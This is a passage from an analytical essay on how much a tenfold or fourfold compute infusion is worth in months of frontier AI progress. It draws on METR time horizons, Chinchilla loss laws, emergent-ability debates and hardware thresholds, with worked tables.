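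The timing fits less well because METR's shorter doubling times begin in 2023 and 2024, so a speed-up that started in October 2025 can explain only the latest part of them. The size of the speed-up should also be treated with caution. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

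Some of the growth may come from compute that developers use after training. A model's horizon can rise with the same training compute if the model spends more compute reasoning about each task. METR limits the tokens (the units of text a model processes) and time for each attempt, and checks whether the limit was high enough. Its horizons therefore include whatever a newer model gains from longer reasoning. The critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks that much of the recent advance came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks. The equation with A and C would assign both kinds of gain to software.

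Finally, part of the speed may come from how horizons are measured. Nguyen and Fithian found that models cross the range from 2 to 30 minutes easily. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-4o (2024) had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) had one of 320 minutes. Of the six doublings between them, 2.6 fall below 30 minutes. A recipient whose models were in the same range would cross it just as easily, so its infusion would keep its value in months. A recipient whose models had already reached an hour would not have that advantage, so the frontier's pace since 2024 would undervalue its infusion.

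The value of a 10x compute infusion depends on which explanation is right. It is still worth about 10 months if the exponent rose for the kind of training the recipient does, but about 6 months if software sped up or the frontier gained from longer reasoning. METR's findings at Anthropic make 6 months more plausible for the frontier's pace in late 2026. The 10-month estimate remains reasonable for a developer well behind the frontier, whose next models will repeat gains that the leaders made when progress was slower.

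### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a yardstick

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on how long people take to complete a task. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, each point equals a little under a month of progress.

Points have no built-in relation to compute, and one way to relate them is circular. An analyst could divide 14 points a year by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year to get about 12 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Converting those 12 points back into months gives 10 months for a 10x infusion, the same result as the input route, because the 14 points a year cancels out.

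It is better to estimate the slope from models that share the same software, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did with the Llama generations. If the Epoch index behaves like their combined scale, a 10x infusion would add about 10 points and a 4x infusion about 6. These gains equal about 8 and 5 months of progress. Assuming software progress of 6x a year gives the same result, because the 6x estimate comes from the same few Llama models.

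The Epoch index and METR's time horizon sometimes show different rates of frontier progress. Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump on METR's chart, but Marcus cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam on which it lies close to the Epoch index's trend. This suggests that part of the recent acceleration is specific to software tasks. An estimate in months based on METR's chart therefore applies to software work, and the same compute infusion may be worth more months on a broader measure.

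The value of an infusion, measured in months of progress, also depends on which models count as the frontier. Anthropic measured its 1.9x acceleration on its own version of the Epoch index and included models it has not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems) that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a step at Mythos. If a 10x infusion was worth 10 months at the earlier pace, it would be worth about 5 at the pace inside Anthropic. An analyst comparing released Chinese and American models should use the public pace, while one studying what the leading laboratories can do internally needs the faster one.

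Log-linear gains can also be expressed in terms of human ability. Redwood Research suggests that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model's ability by about one standard deviation of human ability in a profession. On that estimate, a 10x infusion would take a model from the middle of a profession to about the 84th percentile, and a 4x infusion would take it to about the 73rd. The estimate rests partly on exam results. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the law school admission test but only 0.5 higher on the SAT, a university entrance test. Redwood Research gives the estimate very wide error bars, and its other methods produced higher figures.

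None of these measures covers messy work very well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal data show much shorter time horizons on real research tasks than METR's chart suggests, and that horizons at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's new judgement tasks, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

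Slower growth on real research work does not by itself make an infusion worth more months, because the return to compute may be lower there too. The exponent of 0.454 comes from benchmarks with clear right answers. Combining it with the slower pace of real research work would be a mistake, because the gain and the frontier rate would come from different kinds of task.

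## Diminishing gains and ceilings

Under the power law assumed in the previous section, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, no matter how much compute has already been used. Critics of this assumption often argue that returns are "saturating", but they use the word for at least three different problems. A test can run out of hard questions, a capability can stop responding to compute, and a training stage can use up its data. Each problem affects an estimate in months differently.

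### Three kinds of saturation

Test scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they must level off even if models keep improving. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord makes this point about straight trend lines on benchmark charts and suggests that a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) is more accurate near either end.

A test's ceiling badly distorts gains expressed in months of progress when the recipient and the leader are at different points on the test. Suppose an infusion lifts a trailing developer from 50 to 65 per cent, while the frontier rises from 94 to 97 per cent in a year. Dividing 15 points by 3 points a year gives five years of progress, although the leader halved its errors in that year and may have improved more than the trailing developer. For a recipient that already scores 97 per cent, the conversion understates the gain, because no infusion can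 add more than 3 points. A harder test or a scale that combines many tests can correct these errors.

If a recipient has reached a real ceiling, an infusion adds nothing to its capability, and even a better test would show no gain. A recipient below the ceiling still gains the usual number of months, provided that it follows the same curve as the leaders and the analyst uses the pace at which the leaders moved through that part of the curve.

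A compute infusion loses some of its value when data run short, because the developer gets more chips but no additional text to train on. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) identifies the supply of high-quality text as a possible limit on pretraining and the supply of practice tasks as a possible limit on RL. How much value an infusion loses depends on how pretraining responds to model size and data separately.

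### The pretraining loss law

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. The best-known formula for it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Researchers often call the result the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team then trained according to it:

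L = E + P ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + Q ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and P, Q, α and β are constants fitted to the data. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and its data become, because language is partly unpredictable.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer that divides its compute well between size and data increases both at about the same rate. The loss then depends on compute alone, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) sets out:

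L − E ∝ C<sup>−δ</sup>, where δ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

The loss above the floor therefore follows a power law. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refits the constants, and its values give δ of about 0.18, so every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor. The table applies this fit to runs of different sizes as an illustration.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor | Fall from the last tenfold increase |
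|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.032 | 0.215 | 0.109 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.960 | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.912 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.880 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.859 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Plotting the second column against the logarithm of compute gives a curve that flattens towards 1.82, which looks like a ceiling. For the same models, plotting the logarithm of the third column instead gives a straight line, which looks like steady progress.

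Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) warns about charts that hide how much compute progress takes. In a 2020 OpenAI study, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute, yet the chart showed a straight line from corner to corner because both axes were logarithmic and cropped to fit. The essay also notes that the Chinchilla curve bends even when both axes are logarithmic, and interprets this as worse than a power law. A floor on the loss produces this kind of bend. Gwern's *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* reserves the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power law predicts, and the shrinking gains in the table don't meet that definition.

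Nobody knows the loss floor precisely. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points by reading colours off a published chart, and got 1.82. They traced the difference mainly to a fitting program that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The choice of estimate matters at frontier scale. With the original constants, the predicted loss of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run is 1.79, which is below the refitted floor. The largest runs used in either fit were probably more than a thousand times smaller than such a run.

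A model whose loss is near the floor may still be far from a ceiling in capability. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cautions that loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. The same 10x infusion that removes a third of the loss above the floor makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, by the exponent Whitfill and colleagues measured.

### What running out of text costs in months

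The loss law gives an estimate of how much a data shortage reduces the gain from extra compute. Suppose a developer has 1.7 trillion tokens, the right amount for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP under the refitted constants, and can find no more. It can then use a compute infusion only to train a bigger model. A 10x infusion lowers its loss by 0.040, compared with 0.048 if it had enough text. A developer with plenty of text would get the same 0.040 reduction from a 6.4x infusion.

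If the frontier's effective compute grows 15x a year and the leaders are not short of text, the 10x infusion is worth about 8 months instead of 10, and a 4x infusion is worth about 5.4 months instead of 6.1. The reduction is much larger for a second 10x infusion, which would be worth under 5 months. The model's loss would never fall below 1.89, however large the model became. If the leaders also run short of text, they progress more slowly and the infusion regains some of its value in months, but the models are no better.

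Developers can train on the same text more than once, and researchers have extended the law to cover this by counting repeated text for less than new text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the extended law wrongly assumes loss on unseen text never rises as training continues. Repeating data too often can make a model worse, so the law probably overstates what an infusion adds then.

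### A return that falls with scale

A capability can also respond less and less to compute without ever reaching a ceiling. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that gave them the exponent of 0.454. Their alternative formula adds one constant, ρ:

log Y = starting level + s × (C<sup>ρ</sup> − 1) ÷ ρ

The exponent is now s × C<sup>ρ</sup>, so it changes with compute. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary power law. The best fit had a negative ρ, so each extra 1% of compute lengthens the horizon by less as models grow. R-squared rose from 0.949 to 0.972.

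The improvement is modest for a formula with an extra constant, fitted to 30 points from two model families. The data had already been corrected for Llama's fixed training text, so the fixed text alone should not explain the bend. But the correction uses the Chinchilla loss formula, whose constants are disputed, and those constants could account for some of the bend.

Even a slight bend has a large effect on forecasts. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth, based on OpenAI's spending projections, would delay future milestones. With the constant exponent, a time horizon of one week arrives 2 years later than if compute had kept to its trend. With the falling exponent, it arrives 7 years later, because each step towards a longer horizon needs more compute than the last, so slower compute growth delays it more.

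With diminishing gains, the value of an infusion depends on how much compute the recipient already has. Suppose ρ is −0.1, which lowers the exponent by about a fifth for each tenfold increase in compute, and the frontier's horizon keeps doubling every 207 days. A recipient whose exponent is 0.454 before the infusion gains about 9 months from 10x compute, compared with 10 months under the power law. A recipient that starts with 100 times as much compute as the first gains about 6 months. If the falling exponent also slows the frontier, both the 9-month and 6-month figures rise.

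### An S-shaped curve

Real ceilings are easiest to see on an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model achieves x ÷ (1 + x) of the greatest possible gain in some capability, where x is its compute divided by the compute at the curve's midpoint. At x = 1, it has half of the possible gain. The table shows how many percentage points each infusion adds.

| x before the infusion | Share of the possible gain | 4x infusion adds | 10x infusion adds |
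|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3 points | 8 points |
| 0.1 | 9% | 19 points | 41 points |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points | 41 points |
| 10 | 91% | 7 points | 8 points |

A trailing developer at x = 1 therefore gains more than four times as much capability from a 4x infusion as a leader at x = 10. The infusion cuts its gap to the leader from 41 points to 11. This closes nearly three-quarters of the capability gap, although the infusion closes only 60 per cent of the compute gap, measured in logarithms. The leader has little capability left to gain, however many chips it adds.

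The advantage disappears if the follower is too far behind. At x = 0.01, a 4x infusion adds 3 points, less than half of what it adds for the leader at x = 10. To claim that chips help a follower more than a leader, an analyst has to show that the leader is on the upper bend of the curve and the follower is on the steep part.

This difference disappears when the gains are measured in months, as it would on any rising curve. If the frontier's effective compute keeps growing 15x a year, the follower's 30-point gain and the leader's 7-point gain are both worth about 6 months.

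### Did pretraining stop paying?

The best-known claim that a ceiling has already appeared concerns pretraining. In October 2025, Ord argued that the scaling-up of pretraining had "stalled out" in the previous year or two, and that RL and longer reasoning had taken its place. This claim describes what developers did, but it doesn't establish whether larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains or developers had found a better use for their compute.

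GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the main evidence for weak returns. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 but performed worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much to use. OpenAI announced a month and a half after the release that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, replies that people compared it with the wrong models. OpenAI had released many improved models in the two years after GPT-4, which hid the gain from size alone. To isolate that gain, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another and which differ mainly in compute. GPT-4.5 came out on the trend or above it.

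This result makes a collapse in returns unlikely, but the test is too lenient to detect a moderate decline. The Llama 3 trend is probably too flat, because Meta trained its larger models on the same text as the smaller ones. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better post-training, and a commenter on the post noted that this effect is hard to separate out without access to the underlying base models.

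People could easily disagree about such a model, as the loss law shows. With the refitted constants, a run of GPT-4's estimated size has a loss of 1.90, and one ten times larger has a loss of 1.87. The larger run reduces total loss by 1.4 per cent, or the loss above the floor by a third.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a numbered GPT model had used less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns on post-training. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and new reasoning methods let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget.

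A sceptic can answer that OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 if the larger model were so much better. Epoch AI argues that post-training a model of that size would have taken too much time, or too much compute for experiments, when competitors were pressing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips. A pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, and OpenAI needed them to serve its users. On this account, a compute infusion would have been more valuable during the pause than the models released at the time suggest, because developers lacked chips.

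Ord's later position is more limited than "stalled out" suggests. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he says that pretraining is becoming less effective at producing practically useful capabilities, and that this could happen even if the loss laws continue to hold, though he is neutral on whether they will. He expects compute scaling to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027, but allows that new methods may keep the overall trend rising as a series of stacked S-curves.

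### The evidence from 2026

OpenAI has since published the log-perplexity of its base models, which is their loss on text held out of training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in the series between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That supports Ord's description of the period. The loss improved from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2 and a further one for an unreleased model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation that pretraining has not hit a limit.

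Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of unseen text is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi doubts that this explains the pattern.

Even if the series is accurate, it shows that pretraining improved, not that compute caused the improvement. OpenAI's compute grew. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra trained for 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000. But software also improved a great deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports reaching the same capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute that the company's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed. The investor Tunguz relays a remark from Google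 that the improvement from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as large as any it had seen, with "no walls in sight", but that comparison also mixes compute and software.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-agent developer Magic, gives a more informative comparison because its runs share a recipe. Magic trained models at four levels of training compute, from about 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and measured their loss in bits per byte, which accounts for differences in how models split text. On private code, the three tenfold increases in compute lowered the loss by 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. On research papers and mathematics problems, the last increase also lowered the loss by less than half as much as the one before. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts a reduction about two-thirds as large as the previous one.

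By Gwern's standard this would be a genuine case of diminishing returns, but the evidence is only four runs by one company, which published the figures itself. The earlier gains had hardly shrunk, so if the runs are exactly ten times apart, the figures do not fit any single power law with a floor. Poor tuning of the largest run would explain them as well as a ceiling would. Magic also claims to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, which would mean that its software changed far more than its returns to scale did.

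There is good evidence that scaling paused between 2023 and 2025, but only weak evidence that returns fell below what the loss scaling law predicts. The pause still affects estimates of an infusion's value in months of frontier progress. An analyst who measured the frontier's pace by OpenAI's base models before GPT-5.3 would find almost no progress, and would conclude that a pretraining infusion was worth many years. The pace since then would give a far smaller figure. Neither pace describes the frontier as a whole, which kept advancing through post-training while its base models stalled.

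### When software advances and compute no longer helps

One way software progress can enter the calculation is by multiplying compute, as in Y = F(A × C). If F goes flat, neither better software nor a compute infusion adds anything, the frontier stops advancing, and the output route divides zero by zero. The savings that Meta and Magic report are largely of this kind, because they let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute.

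Other improvements raise the curve itself, as the term b does in the equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted. Better data or a new training method might do this. The frontier can then keep advancing even when extra compute adds little and the value of an infusion falls towards zero.

Suppose that compute grows 5x a year and that software adds 4.8 points a year regardless of the returns to compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the frontier gains 11.8 points a year, and the months match those of the standard case. In the other rows, the return to compute is lower for both the recipient and the frontier.

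| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Frontier gain per year | 4x infusion (months) | 10x infusion (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 2.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the return to compute does not halve the months, because the frontier loses part of its own growth as well.

The result reverses if only the leaders have reached the flat part of the curve. A trailing developer would still gain 10 points from a 10x infusion while the frontier advanced by 4.8 points a year, so the infusion would be worth 25 months at the frontier's current pace. The leaders once took about 10 months to make the same gain. The 25-month figure is better for estimating how quickly the follower could close the gap, and the 10-month figure for estimating how far the chips would take it along the leaders' old path.

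## Sudden gains at a compute threshold

Extra compute adds almost nothing on a flat stretch of the curve. For some capabilities, models seem to fail at a task over a wide range of compute and then succeed with a little more. An infusion would be worth far more than a figure in months suggests if it took a developer past such a point, and far less if it stopped just short.

Sudden gains can come from all-or-nothing scoring, tasks that need many steps in a row, methods that work only at large scale, and the minimum amount of hardware needed to run a model. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. The other causes change what the developer can actually do.

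### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues popularised the idea of sudden gains with scale in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not predict it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. They collected dozens of examples, with the training compute at which each ability first appeared.

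| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, with the working written out | 8.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | LaMDA |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | GPT-3 |
| Solving mathematical word problems by reasoning in steps | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | LaMDA |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | GPT-3 |
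| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | PaLM |

The last row shows how easily people can mistake a compute threshold for a flaw in the model. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which used the same basic design and about eight times as much compute, then did much better than chance. A 10x infusion would have taken a developer from GPT-3's scale past PaLM's. It is unclear whether a 4x infusion would have been enough to beat chance, because Chinchilla, with about 1.6 times GPT-3's compute, also did no better than chance, and Wei and colleagues report no result between that scale and PaLM's.

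A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked whether the jumps came from the tests. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), starts from the smooth fall in a model's error on each token. If an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only when every token is right, then:

accuracy ≈ p<sup>L</sup>

If p, the chance of getting one token right, rises steadily from 60 to 90 per cent, accuracy on a five-token answer rises from 8 to 59 per cent. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue, but it gives curves much like the published ones.

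GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped with model size, but scores for the same answers improved smoothly when researchers counted the wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the small models were slightly better than chance. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities previously identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer.

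Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they argued that the improvement in loss doesn't predict the scale at which accuracy will rise sharply, and that some jumps occur on classification tasks, where no answer is partly correct.

The critics' evidence also has gaps. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to measure arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also note that performance on a few tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, jumps even with partial credit.

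When an analyst uses the output route, the scoring rule can greatly change how valuable an infusion appears. If the test accepted only perfect answers, a small infusion would seem to add very little for a recipient whose model gets each token right 60 per cent of the time, but would seem to be a breakthrough for a recipient at 85 per cent. Loss or partial credit gives a steadier measure of both gains.

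### Jumps in single training runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a single run at each size could easily produce a curve with a sudden jump.

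The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain them. There was also a minimum depth, since models with only one layer never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were.

The same pattern appeared in larger models. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of two Qwen models 80 times and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at or above chance. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about chance or better.

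Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden gains. They used ten copies of each of five models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for the point in training when each copy learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten copies of each of the two largest models learned to do this, but some copies of the smaller models never did. The skill appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump recovered most of the skill.

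These experiments are good evidence that an individual model can acquire a skill suddenly. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because the skills were simple and even the largest model Baherwani and colleagues studied had about 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3.

Sun and Wang studied thousands of openly available models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. However, these models differ in data and training methods as well as size. If each model family improved suddenly at a different size, the average across families would still look smooth.

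An abrupt change can be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted a formula for when a model acquires one copying mechanism, and it worked across three random starting points. Nobody has such a formula for most abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved reliably with scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

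The compute needed to cross a threshold can also fall over time. Du and colleagues, as reported by Berti and colleagues, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found that performance on several tests rose sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain value, regardless of model size. If the threshold is a level of loss, better software lets developers reach it with less compute. At software progress of 3x a year, an ability that needed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2022 would need about 10<sup>21</sup> in 2026. A recipient with current methods may therefore have passed many of the thresholds in the table long before its infusion arrives.

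### Tasks with many steps in a row

Smooth progress can cause a real jump when a task has many steps and a single failure ruins the whole task. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes a 32-step task in about 3 per cent of attempts, since 0.9<sup>32</sup> is about 0.034. At 95 per cent reliability per step, it succeeds in about 19 per cent of attempts. The formula is the same as for long answers, but here the jump matters to the user, who may have no use for 31 correct steps out of 32.

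The power law from the earlier section on steady gains links infusions to these figures. If the horizon grows because errors per step become rarer, as that section describes, a 4x infusion cuts the error rate to 53 per cent of its former level and a 10x infusion cuts it to 35 per cent. The table shows an illustrative calculation of the chance of finishing all 32 steps.

| Reliability per step before the infusion | Before | After 4x | After 10x |
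|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.001% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 90% | 3% | 17% | 32% |
| 99% | 72% | 84% | 89% |

At the standard frontier rate, every 4x infusion in the table is worth about 6 months and every 10x infusion about 10 months. The developer that starts at 70 per cent still cannot rely on its model for this task after a 10x infusion, while the one that starts at 90 per cent goes from almost certain failure to succeeding about one time in three.

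The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. The later Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, only about a third more, but completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts.

If all the steps were equally hard and the first failure ended an attempt, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22 per cent of the time, and one that averaged 22 steps would finish about 46 per cent of the time. Both models finished less often. A few difficult steps probably stopped most attempts, although ten attempts per model is too few to be sure. When a few steps are much harder than the rest, the chance of finishing depends more on whether a model has a particular skill than on its general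 reliability, so it is harder to predict from compute.

Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks. According to the institute's abstract for *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed at a fixed token budget rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. No model finished the whole sequence in that period, so a count of completed attacks would have shown no progress.

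The models differ in software as well as compute, so the jump between them cannot be attributed to compute alone. The AI Security Institute also warns that the simulated network has no active defenders, so the institute cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

A compute infusion might also let a developer use methods that are useless with less compute. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, divides algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones, which already help in small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the model is large.

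Josephson and his team at the University of Chicago trained a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. For each advance, they estimated how much more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without it. Three compute-independent advances together were equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much compute. For compute-dependent advances, the team relied on published results, which showed gains of 10x to 50x or more. The transformer accounts for most of these gains.

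The 3.5x was measured on one small model and the 10x to 50x comes from the literature, so the two are only loosely comparable. The only compute-dependent advance the team tested itself was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It did not improve loss in the small model. But as a commenter on Josephson's cross-post replied, its purpose is to make finished models cheaper to run, which the experiment did not measure.

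The commenter's main objection was that researchers found the largest advances with very little compute. The original experiments on the transformer, multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) took around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or about an hour on one H100. That is about seven orders of magnitude less than a frontier training run. The transformer was also a large improvement in small models. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found it well ahead of the LSTM at an easy level of loss, with a lead that grew at harder levels. This pattern fits a gain that grows steadily with scale better than one that appears only past a threshold.

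The commenter acknowledged a weakness in the objection. Large advances are probably the easiest to notice in small experiments, so smaller and more recent improvements may need more compute to find.

Lourie and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. They showed that models with as few as 4 million parameters follow the usual scaling laws, but only after very thorough tuning. When they tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, they saw no reliable pattern, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. With this approach they settled a design question that had taken the field nearly three years, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. But their forecasts became unreliable when they extrapolated far beyond the sizes they had trained.

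A recipient of new chips doesn't usually need to discover these methods, because it can copy the published ones. Its gain from them depends on whether they start to work at its new scale. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies sometimes find improvements worth about 2x. If an infusion takes a recipient past the scale at which one of these begins to help, a 4x infusion acts like 8x and is worth about 9 months instead of 6, and a 10x infusion acts like 20x and is worth about 13 months instead of 10. An improvement worth 10x would add 10 months to the value of either infusion.

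Few recipients could expect such an extra gain from a well-known method. DeepSeek already used several compute-dependent methods in DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek needed a large cluster to use these methods, but a much smaller one than its American competitors had.

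### The smallest useful amount of hardware

A model cannot run unless the chips can hold it in memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least nine of them, and in practice more. A laboratory with four H100s could not run the model after a 2x infusion, which would give it 640 gigabytes, but could after a 4x infusion.

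Developers can lower this minimum by storing each parameter with fewer bits, but only to a limited extent. Berti and colleagues report that a model's performance holds up under such compression up to a point and then collapses, and that larger models tolerate more compression.

The minimum number of chips needed to train a model depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would be about 58 days on 2,000 chips, 232 days on 500 and 19 months on 200. In those 19 months the frontier's effective compute would grow about 75x at the standard rate, so the model would be badly out of date when it was finished. The project is impractical for a developer with 500 chips, but a 4x infusion would cut it to about two months.

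These thresholds matter most to universities, small companies and countries with few chips. A national stock of millions of H100-equivalents is far above them, as are the leading Chinese developers. For recipients above the thresholds, memory and cluster size determine how many models they can train and how many users they can serve. A figure in months of progress leaves out both effects.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

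Suppose that an important ability appears at some unknown level of effective compute above the recipient's current level. An analyst who has no idea where might treat every point within the next two orders of magnitude as equally likely, measured on a logarithmic scale. The chance that an infusion of m crosses the threshold is then:

probability = log<sub>10</sub>(m) ÷ 2

This gives about 30 per cent for a 4x infusion and 50 per cent for a 10x infusion, the same ratio as for the months.

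To compare this with steady progress, suppose that the ability is worth 100 points. In the smooth case, the recipient gains the points evenly over the two orders of magnitude. In the threshold case, it gains nothing until it crosses the threshold, then gains all 100 at once. An intermediate case has 25 thresholds, each worth 4 points and placed independently in the same range. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far the result typically falls from the average.

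| Shape of the curve | 4x: average gain | 4x: spread | 10x: average gain | 10x: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 small thresholds | 30 | 9 | 50 | 10 |
| One large threshold | 30 | 46 | 50 | 50 |

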